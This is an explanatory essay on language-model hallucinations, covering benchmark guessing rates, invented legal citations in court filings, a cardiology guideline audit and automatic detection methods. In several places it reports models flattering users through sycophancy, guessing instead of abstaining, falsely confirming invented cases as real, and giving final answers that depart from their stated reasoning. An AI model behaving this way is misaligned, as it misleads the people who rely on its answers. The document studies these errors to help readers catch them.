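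Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour one that makes far more errors. In OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, but if a correct answer earns a point and an error loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. The newer model was still unreliable, because it was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered (26 of every 48).

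The incentive argument is persuasive about what a developer gains by encouraging guesses, but less persuasive about what causes hallucinations. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The preprint relies on reasoning about scores rather than an experiment in which models began to abstain after developers changed the scoring.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It reported that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guessed instead of abstaining on the questions it failed to answer correctly.

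In the autumn of 2026 this rate varied widely between leading models. It was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for its GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

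A rate of 59 per cent means that a model gives wrong answers to 59 per cent of the questions it does not answer correctly, not that 59 per cent of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. At a rate of 59 per cent, the first gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, so 28 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong. At a rate of 4 per cent, the second gives one or two wrong answers, fewer than 3 per cent of its total. The two models are equally knowledgeable, but someone using the first has far more checking to do.

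Developers can lower the rate without teaching a model many more facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92 to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The rate then rose to 59 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

A low rate doesn't show general ability, either. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' overview page, *All evaluations*, is 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. This can happen, OpenAI explains, because a model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little must judge whether it has learned enough to answer. The rate is useful only together with accuracy, on which GPT-6.2 Astra came second among all models.

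A model can invent an answer even when the prompt explicitly allows it to abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up microbe names, with a prompt that allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models still classified the invented microbes in 34 per cent of the replies. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for gpt-5-nano to 92 per cent for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Both are small models, so size can't explain the difference.

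### Can anyone rely on statistical text?

Critics of language models sometimes draw a sweeping conclusion from the way the models work. The argument runs as follows:

1. A language model picks each word at random from a list of probabilities.
2. Its training rewards likely text, whether or not the text is true.
3. It has no contact with the facts that its text describes.
4. So nobody can rely on its answers, however well they read.

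Random word choice explains why a model can give different answers to the same question. Developers can switch the randomness off so that the model always picks the most probable word. But if the most probable date for a birthday is wrong, the model will then give the same wrong date every time.

There is also direct evidence that many errors are repeatable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks came in 136 families of four closely related prompts, and each model tried every prompt six times without search or other tools. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. Their estimated rate of getting a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four prompts, averaged 86 per cent.

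GPT-6.2 Astra was correct 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try and gave 16 correct answers in a row 92.4 per cent of the time. If its failures had been spread at random, the second figure would have been only about 70 per cent. It was higher because the failures fell mostly on a few prompts that the model got wrong on nearly every try. Weaker models were more erratic. On average across the 18 models, prompts that a model failed all six times accounted for about half of the shortfall in consistency, and prompts with mixed results accounted for the rest. Asking the same question again may therefore expose an erratic error, but it won't expose one that the model repeats every time.

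A small change in a question can also make a model fail. When one of the 12 best models failed within a family of four similar prompts, it usually had trouble with only one and solved the other three on every try. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A correct answer to one question is therefore limited evidence that the model will correctly answer a slightly different one. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model overlooked what the question said and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

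The exam's percentages are not error rates for professional work, because the researchers kept only prompts on which at least one model had failed, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families without images, the nine best models succeeded consistently 83 to 97 per cent of the time. People working alone and without tools solved 91 per cent of the prompts from which the researchers built the final families.

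Pre-training essentially rewards only likely text, but post-training can also reward a model for giving answers confirmed to be correct and for declining to answer. Rewarding truth requires someone or something able to recognise it. Where that is missing, training has to rely on human approval, and people may approve of answers that agree with them. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns life scientists of the resulting tendency of models to agree with users, called sycophancy. A researcher who asks a model to criticise a mistaken interpretation may get a well-written endorsement of it instead.

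Search tools can now put a court's judgment, a patient's record or a security log in front of a model before it answers. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful, and that search does little to prevent calculation errors. The legal research tools and closed attack alerts described earlier show that weak retrieval and empty searches still lead to wrong answers in practice.

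Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Weather forecasts are statistical, and people rely on them because forecasters can compare them with the actual weather. A language model's reliability should likewise be measured task by task, and on some tasks models already do better than experts.

Fluency is weak evidence that an answer is true. It helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it is more common among the right ones. If 80 per cent of a model's answers are right, and 99 per cent of the right answers and 98 per cent of the wrong ones are well written, then learning that an answer is well written raises its probability of being right only from 80 to 80.2 per cent. The difference in fluency between right and wrong answers is often larger with human authors, because someone who has learned to write like a cardiologist has usually learned some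 cardiology. Readers who give fluency the same weight when they judge a language model's answers will trust them too much.

The absence of hedging is not a much better guide. Kelly and colleagues found that, on prompts the models had failed, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39 per cent of the time, Google's 14 per cent and OpenAI's 7 per cent. So most of the wrong answers came without a warning. They did not label the correct answers this way, so the figures do not show whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

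### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

Readers could verify an answer by checking the model's written reasoning if that reasoning faithfully described what produced the answer, as MYCIN's explanations did.

The reasoning steps do affect the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it replied "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Models process text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", and spelling the word out separates the letters so that the model can count them. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55 to 97.5 per cent, but on visual perception tasks only from 67 to 70 per cent. If a model has miscounted the objects in a picture, further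 steps mostly build on the wrong count.

But a model's final answer can differ from the result of its written steps. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model failed to carry out a simple text procedure correctly. In 42 of them, the model had derived the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. A reader who checked only the derivation would have approved a wrong answer. Another language model labelled the cases, and most came from the smallest models, so the share may well be different for the largest ones. Still, the cases show that a model's written steps don't determine its answer the way MYCIN's rules determined its conclusions.

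The opposite failure is harder to see. A model may reach its answer on one basis and justify it on another, and the justification may be sensible. The prose of the two mailbox explanations gave no sign of which verdict was wrong.

A checker can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the model again. If the model gave rapid mailbox logins as the reason for its verdict, and the verdict stays the same when the logins are spread over a working day, their timing probably didn't produce it. This test takes extra runs and covers one reason at a time. It also doesn't show whether the reason is a good one, so the checker has to determine that from the logs.

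A model's written reasoning is most useful as a list of claims to check. If the model writes that a patient's kidney function is normal, a doctor can check the laboratory result, whether or not that claim affected the model's advice.

### Expert systems and language models compared

| | Expert system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only the subjects in its rules; MYCIN chose from 120 organisms | Almost any subject; weakest on arbitrary details that are rare in the training text |
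| Repeatability | The same entries and rules give the same conclusion | Answers can change between tries and between close variants of a question |
| Traceability | A record of every rule used, though often not of the reason for the rule | Sources and written steps that a reader can check, but no dependable record of what produced the answer |
| Behaviour outside its knowledge | Can fail abruptly, or accept an absurd entry without noticing | Abstains or guesses; leading models guessed on 4 to 59 per cent of the questions they could not answer correctly |
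| Correction of a known error | An expert edits the rule, then reruns old cases | No single rule to edit; developers retrain the model or supply better instructions and sources, then test again |

The last row matters when an organisation finds a mistake. When a specialist corrected a dose in ONCOCIN, the new dose applied to every patient the rule covered. With a language model, the organisation can put the correct dose in a document for the model to retrieve, but this helps only if the search finds the document and the model follows it.

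Retraining is less predictable. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on new facts at first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it. Repeating the question that exposed the error is not enough to check a correction, since a model can answer one wording correctly on every try and fail another. Whoever makes the correction should test several variants of the question, several times each, and rerun cases that the model used to get right.

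## The kinds of error found in expert work

A reviewer can expose an invented court case by looking up the citation, but that won't catch a wrong dose or a missing warning. Reviewers therefore have to know which kinds of error a model's text may contain and what it takes to notice each one. Most errors in a legal memo, a medical recommendation or a verdict on a security alert are one of seven kinds.

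| Kind of error | What is wrong | What a reader has to do to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The cited case, paper or witness does not exist | Search for it in a collection that ought to contain it |
| Unsupported claim | The source exists but does not say what the text claims | Open the source and read the relevant passage |
| Outdated rule | The statement was right under an earlier law or guideline | Find the version that applies on the relevant date |
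| Wrong number | A dose, deadline or threshold differs from the correct one | Compare the figure and its unit with the source |
| Wrong case | The rule is right, but this client or patient does not meet its conditions | Compare each condition with the facts |
| Omission | The text leaves out a fact, exception, test or risk that would change the decision | Work through the case afresh, or use a list of what the answer should contain |
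| Unwarranted certainty | The text is firmer than the evidence allows | Compare the wording with the strength of the evidence, and look for facts that nobody has established |

A careful non-specialist with the right document can often catch an invented source or a wrong number. Recognizing that a rule doesn't fit the case, or that something is missing, requires the facts of the case and usually some expert training. Even an easily checked error gives no outward sign that it needs checking. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that transcribe handwritten prescriptions, points out that a dose of 50 misread as 500 looks to the pharmacist exactly like a correct reading.

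### Invented and unsupported citations

The best-known invented sources are in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that *Varghese* and the other cases were real. His check was not independent because he used the same model that had invented the cases. In June 2023 the court imposed a $5,000 penalty, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

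The judge attached the fake decision to his opinion as a warning. According to the UNC Law Library, the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, imported its full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days they replaced the text with an image.

Other false citations are harder to notice. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the errors in American court filings into five types:

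- The case does not exist.
- The name belongs to one case and the reference number to another.
- The case is real, but the page cited does not support the statement.
- The quoted words do not appear in the decision.
- The decision does not support the point for which the lawyer cites it.

Their example of the last type is a filing in a Pennsylvania defamation case. The lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* as requiring a plaintiff to show the exact content and origin of the defamatory words. The decision contains nothing on that point. Because the case is real, only reading the decision would reveal the error.

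Liu and colleagues also measured how often models produce the first two types. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 per cent with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, and 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. These figures exclude real cases cited for points they do not support, so the full error rates must be higher. The newer models cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which gives a reader more to check.

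A model given the right text invents less but can still misread it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes models that had the authoritative legal material and still distorted it or stretched it too far. For instance, a model may misstate what a court decided or attribute a legal standard to the wrong authority.

Two older Stanford University studies measured how often AI systems hallucinated on legal questions. The first, published in 2024, tested general chatbots on questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. The second, by Magesh and colleagues, found rates of 17 to 33 per cent in specialised research tools, which *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) identifies as Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask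 Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so their figures cover more kinds of error than those of Liu and colleagues. Developers have long since replaced the models tested in both studies, so these rates should not be applied to current products.

### Court cases in 2026

Courts are still finding false citations, and far more of them than in 2023. Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill reports that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) breaks down the American cases by year: 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025, and 668 in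 2026 up to 27 July. Of those 668, people without a lawyer were responsible for 405 and lawyers for 256.

These are counts of decisions in which a court addressed the problem, and many ended with a warning. They are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Part of the growth may come from judges and opponents who have learned to look for false citations.

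Several of the 2026 cases involve arbitrators or judges as well as lawyers. Charlotin's database records that in April a Québec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. Errors also occur with specialised legal tools. An April entry lists a lawyer who cited seven fabricated cases and names LexisNexis as the tool.

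A lawyer's false citations can also harm the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false citations. The judge later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

A lawyer's brief in New Mexico contained invented evidence. Stephen Aarons, who was appealing a client's murder conviction, gave ChatGPT a transcript and other case papers and expected "a bulletproof summary". His brief then described witnesses who did not exist and police testimony that nobody had given. The state's supreme court fined him $5,000 in September 2026 and held him in contempt, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. To find these errors, a reader would have had to compare the summary with the trial record,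 because looking up every legal citation would not have exposed them.

### An audit of answers on heart disease

Medicine has no public register of this kind, but researchers can examine a model's answers claim by claim. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this for answers about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. They wrote 160 questions, 100 of them about patients from published case reports, and a practising internist reviewed every question.

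GPT-5.4 answered each question in six or seven sentences without seeing the guidelines. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into single claims and compared each general claim with five passages retrieved from the guidelines. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving passages and ran each three times. On the first pass, the checking model flagged 606 claims, counting repeats, as contradicting the guidelines. The researchers examined every flag by hand.

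Only 284 of the 606 flagged claims were true hallucinations. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guidelines and the checking model was wrong. Another 50 claims were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have roughly doubled the total.

The same false claim often appeared in several runs, so the 284 instances contained 59 distinct claims. The internist confirmed that each was false.

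| Error in the claim | Distinct claims | Share of 59 | Nearest of the seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numeric threshold | 25 | 42.4% | Wrong number |
| Wrong strength or direction of a recommendation | 14 | 23.7% | Unwarranted certainty, where the claim is too firm |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 | 13.6% | Unwarranted certainty, where the grade is too high |
| Wrong group of patients | 6 | 10.2% | Wrong case |
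| Fabricated attribution | 6 | 10.2% | Unsupported claim |

Fabricated attribution here means citing a part of the guideline for something it does not contain. Most of the other erroneous claims were nearly correct. The internist also reviewed 100 claims that the checking model had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. Two of the five gave the threshold for a fast atrial heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Another presented a treatment that doctors "should consider" as one that the guideline plainly recommends. A cardiologist could easily miss either mistake because the rest of the sentence is right.

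The study's design affects these shares. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to be specific about thresholds and not to hedge, which makes wrong numbers and overconfident wording more likely. They also withheld the guidelines, and a model that could look up a threshold would probably get fewer wrong. The 59 claims came from only 39 questions, and one clinician confirmed them all, so small differences between the rows mean little. The conclusion that errors of number and strength far outnumbered false attributions is much safer.

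The checking model's mistakes also introduced new errors, because the system rewrote whatever the checking model flagged. These rewrites made 15 distinct correct claims wrong.

### Wrong cases, omissions and false certainty

A model can answer questions about a rule correctly and still apply it badly. Karp and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the qualifying exam for members of Poland's public procurement appeal chamber. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but none passed the part that required a written judgment on a set of facts. Their judgments contained misapplied rules, wrong citations and weak arguments.

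To catch a misapplied rule, a reader has to check whether the facts satisfy each of its conditions. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways models misapply rules in legal work. A model may match a fact to the wrong condition, confuse the parties' roles, leave out a material fact, or ignore an exception to the rule. The last two are omissions, and everything the model did write can still be accurate.

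Unwarranted certainty often takes the form of a precise figure. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared engineering documents written by models with a human expert's. Text-similarity software could not tell the two apart, but close reading showed that the models' documents contained unsupported numerical estimates and settled requirements before anyone had the information to do so. The reader has to ask where each figure came from, because a figure with no source may have no source that contradicts it either.

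A model may also answer firmly when the user has left out something essential, where a good adviser would ask for it. Lou and Shin warn that people without lawyers often don't know which facts matter and so fail to mention them. They cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which extra training in reasoning made models 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining questions they could not answer.

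### Hard cases

A correct conclusion can rest on a false citation. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and search software on questions of Chinese law. On questions with a fixed answer, 68 per cent of the responses that reached the correct answer still contained at least one substantive legal error in their reasoning. Anyone who marked only the final answers would have given these responses full credit. The rate for everyday questions may well be lower, because the researchers had selected fixed-answer questions that six other models failed on every try, and another language model graded the reasoning.

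Such an answer should count as right in its conclusion and wrong in its support. The support matters because a reader who can't tell whether the conclusion is right has nothing else to go by. In court, an argument's force also often comes from the decision it cites. A New York lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations argued that 90 per cent of his citations were accurate. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the court was unimpressed and fined him $5,000 for the fake ones.

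A report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government cited academic papers that did not exist and quoted words that a federal judge had never written. The report cost about A$440,000 and reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. In October 2025 the government published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and Deloitte agreed to repay part of the fee.

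The department maintained that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but removing a false reference does not show that it is. Rudge observed that several real references had sometimes replaced a single invented one, and took this as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. If so, the writers had reached their conclusion first and added the evidence afterwards.

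A citation can also pair an invented case with a real reference number. One model in the tests by Liu and colleagues cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with a number that belongs to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Someone who looks up only the number will find a real decision and may not check further. UNC Law Library notes that Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same number. This error can reasonably be classed as an invented source, since the decision that the text describes does not exist.

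Outdated rules are a difficult kind of error because they were once correct. Masimov and colleagues counted the 37 claims from other guideline versions separately from true hallucinations, which is fair if the aim is to measure invention. But for a patient treated today, an old threshold can be as harmful as an invented one. In law, the older rule is sometimes the right one, because a court may have to apply the law in force when the events took place. A reader therefore needs to know the relevant date before calling a rule outdated.

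An error can be both an omission and a misstatement. Suppose a memo gives the general deadline for an appeal but leaves out an exception that halves it for this client. The memo therefore also gives the client the wrong deadline. "Omission" is the more useful label for a reviewer, because checking the stated deadline against the statute would confirm it, and the reviewer has to search for exceptions to find the error.

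### Why public cases give a distorted picture

Court decisions mainly record invented sources, but they alone give a misleading picture of the errors models make. Fabricated citations were the most frequent type among the more than 400 incidents examined in Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), although misrepresented precedents were also common. Of the newest 50 entries in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, 42 involved fabricated material and 15 involved misrepresented cases, but only one involved misrepresentation alone. In the cardiology audit, false attributions made up only about a tenth of the confirmed errors.

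Some of this contrast is real, because lawyers ask models for case names and reference numbers, rare and arbitrary details that models tend to get wrong, while the cardiology questions asked what a guideline recommends. The two sets of figures also count different things, so they can't show how much the court cases exaggerate the share of invented sources.

The database probably exaggerates how common fabricated cases are relative to other errors. An incident is included only after someone has noticed the error and a court has addressed it in a decision. An analysis of these cases published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations in a hearing, because there was no written opinion yet. A fabricated case is easy to prove, since a judge can search for it and find nothing, and no honest lawyer would knowingly cite it. An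 argument that stretches a real case too far is much more ambiguous. Lawyers made such arguments long before chatbots existed, so a judge may reject one without asking who or what wrote it.

The errors in the Deloitte report became public in the same way. Rudge could recognise a non-existent book from outside the project, but he would have needed access to the welfare system to find a mistake in the report's analysis of it.

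Omissions are the least likely errors to be counted. If a brief leaves out an important precedent, the opposing lawyer may well point it out, but both sides will treat this as ordinary argument. Nothing in the brief shows that a model caused the omission. Charlotin's labels in those 50 entries are "fabricated", "false quotes" and "misrepresented", and none of them fits an omitted precedent.

Studies can also miss omissions. Masimov and colleagues broke each answer into the claims it made, so none of their 606 flags could be for a warning that GPT-5.4 had left out. Researchers can find omissions if they first write down what a complete answer contains. Somil and colleagues could count the medicines that a model had missed because people had already transcribed every prescription. The NOHARM study, which listed what a complete answer contained for each patient, found that most of the severe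 errors were omissions.

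## Detecting errors automatically

Experts can't look up the source of every statement a model writes, so developers have built software that searches for errors before a person reads the text. This software can compare the answer with sources, ask the model the same question again, have another model judge the answer, or apply fixed rules. These methods catch different errors, and some share the weaknesses of the model they are checking.

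### Comparing claims with sources

Suppose a model writes: "Because her kidney function is normal, the patient can take the standard dose of 500 mg for five days." A program can check this sentence in three steps:

1. It splits the sentence into claims that can each be true or false: the patient's kidney function is normal, the standard dose is 500 mg, and the usual course lasts five days. It also replaces words such as "her" with a name, because the next steps treat each claim alone.
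2. It retrieves evidence for each claim, in this case the latest laboratory result and an entry in a drug reference.
3. It tests whether the evidence supports the claim. *Natural language inference* models do this by deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it, as *HalluScan* (2026) explains.

The program then flags claims that the evidence contradicts. Stricter versions also flag claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. This can expose an invented source or a wrong number even if the model repeats the mistake every time, because the evidence comes from outside the model. But the check depends on the external knowledge it retrieves, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out.

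Advice can be wrong even when the claims extracted from it are true. The example sentence also implies that the standard dose is suitable for this patient, but the split above omits that claim. If she is allergic to the drug, all three remaining claims still pass the check.

Automatic fact-checking can fail because the program looks up the wrong entry or because the database lacks the fact. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used a program to compare 76 facts produced by GPT-4.1 with Wikidata, a public database of more than 100 million items. The facts were about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. The program confirmed 36, or 47 per cent. It reported another 26 as contradicted, but 24 of those were correct and the program had looked up the wrong item. A search for "Hamlet",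 for example, returned a 1948 film instead of the play. Most of the remaining facts were missing from Wikidata, which has little on who influenced whom.

Flags are often wrong, as 235 of the 606 were in the cardiology audit. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and that a checker catches 80 per cent of the false claims but also flags 10 per cent of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so only about 30 per cent of its flags are right. Someone still has to read all 135 flagged claims, and the checker has missed ten false ones.

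Omissions are even harder to detect, because a missing warning leaves no claim to test. A program can find some of them by checking whether each item in the source appears in the answer. This works when the answer should cover everything in a particular record, such as a list of the patient's medicines, but not when nobody knows in advance which of a thousand pages contains the exception that matters.

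### Agreement among repeated answers

A program can also look for errors without consulting a source, by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. If the model is guessing, the answers will probably differ, as they did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

Comparing the wording doesn't work, because "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. That example comes from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), which describes how a method called semantic entropy deals with the problem. The program collects several answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other. It then computes

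SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where the sum runs over the clusters and P(c) is the probability of cluster c. The program can add up the model's own probabilities for the answers in a cluster or, more simply, use the cluster's share of the sample.

Suppose a lawyer's software asks a model ten times how long a client has to appeal. Six answers amount to 30 days, three to 14 days and one to 60 days. The entropy is

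−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Other patterns of ten answers give these values:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| Nine agree and one differs | 0.33 |
| Five against five | 0.69 |
| Six, three and one | 0.90 |
| All ten differ | 2.30 |

The software might send every question with an entropy above 0.5 to a lawyer. It would send this one, but the score doesn't show which of the three periods is right.

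Suppose the correct period is 14 days and the model answers "30 days" all ten times. The answers form one cluster with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would also score 0, so no threshold can separate the two cases. More samples would not help if the model kept giving the same answer.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2024 paper showed that the method can detect a subset of hallucinations called confabulations, including on unfamiliar questions. Confabulations are arbitrary wrong answers, which tend to change from one try to the next.

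A later paper, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), measured how much the method misses. For each question that a model had got wrong, the team drew 15 extra answers. An error counted as self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On four small models from 2024 and two sets of trivia and science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

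A score near or below 0.5 is largely to be expected, since the researchers selected errors on which the model gave consistent answers. It is more worrying that, in tests of nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors did not. Checking for agreement may therefore detect a smaller share of errors as models grow. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra on easy puzzles fit this pattern, since most of its failures were on prompts that it got wrong nearly every time.

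In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached an AUROC of only 0.595 on a newer benchmark. A detector that combined it with 30 other signals, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, reached 0.825. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, such a detector would still rate the right one as more suspicious about one time in six.

Once a model has invented a court case in a long document, the judge's name and the facts of the dispute have to fit the invention, so the text that follows becomes more predictable. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it, using four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower for the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. A program that checks a memo sentence by sentence may therefore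 flag the first invention and pass the details built on it. When a reviewer finds one false claim, the sentences after it also need checking against sources, even if the detector has not flagged them.

### Asking another model

A model judge receives an answer and a set of criteria, and returns a score or verdict. It can read free text and comment on weak arguments that a database lookup would miss. But it can also hallucinate, so its verdicts need to be validated against expert judgement.

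*CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on medical answers. The researchers made five versions of each of 40 rare cases, gradually removing the clues that pointed to the diagnosis. Two models worked through all the versions, and a panel of two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the results. The researchers then selected 142 outputs that the panel had scored at 0.25 or less out of 1. Each judge saw the full case, the panel's scoring guide, the complete output and the correct diagnosis. A score of at least 0.75 from a judge counted as a pass.

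| Judge | Failures with a valid score | Failures passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |

Even the strictest automated judge passed nearly half of the failures, and the only one with special medical training passed all of them. In one case, a model's reasoning contained clues to a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer placed the blockage in the first part of the small intestine. The automated judges gave this diagnosis full marks, even though the experts gave it zero.

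These judges were all old or small by late 2026. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the other three have about 8 billion parameters each. Current leading models may do much better, so the percentages should not be applied to them. Two of the four judged outputs that included their own, and HuatuoGPT-o1 scored its own more leniently. The study contained only failures, so it can't show how often the judges would have rejected good answers. Still, it shows that weak judges were unreliable even when they were given the correct diagnosis.

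Newer judges can disagree widely. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five of them check the answers of two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were recent commercial models. The other three were current open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, which a university could run on its own computers. Each judge had to flag any answer that presented an invented or unsupported claim as fact.

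| Judge | Flagged, Granite-based coach | Flagged, Qwen-based coach | Flags that another judge confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 11.5% | 14% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39% | 68% |

The overall range of 3.5 to 39 per cent covers two coaches, but the range for one of them is nearly as wide. On the same 200 answers from the Qwen-based coach, one judge flagged 9 and another flagged 78. A school might let students practise with this coach if it used only the first judge, but would probably withdraw it if it used only the second.

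No dental expert graded the answers, so nobody knows which judge was most accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 answers that no other judge did. These may be hallucinations that the others missed, or false alarms. A majority vote would discard all 39 flags, which is sensible only if the majority is usually right about such cases. DeShong and colleagues instead propose to include these answers in a later expert review.

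A judge can also lack the evidence it needs. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, used advanced models to write about 2.5 million plausible but wrong pieces of computer code. Some contained an invented import, a line that loads a software package, or part of one, that does not exist. Three judges decided whether each of about 100,000 selected pieces was correct. All three accepted 83.5 per cent of the invented imports and about half of the other errors.

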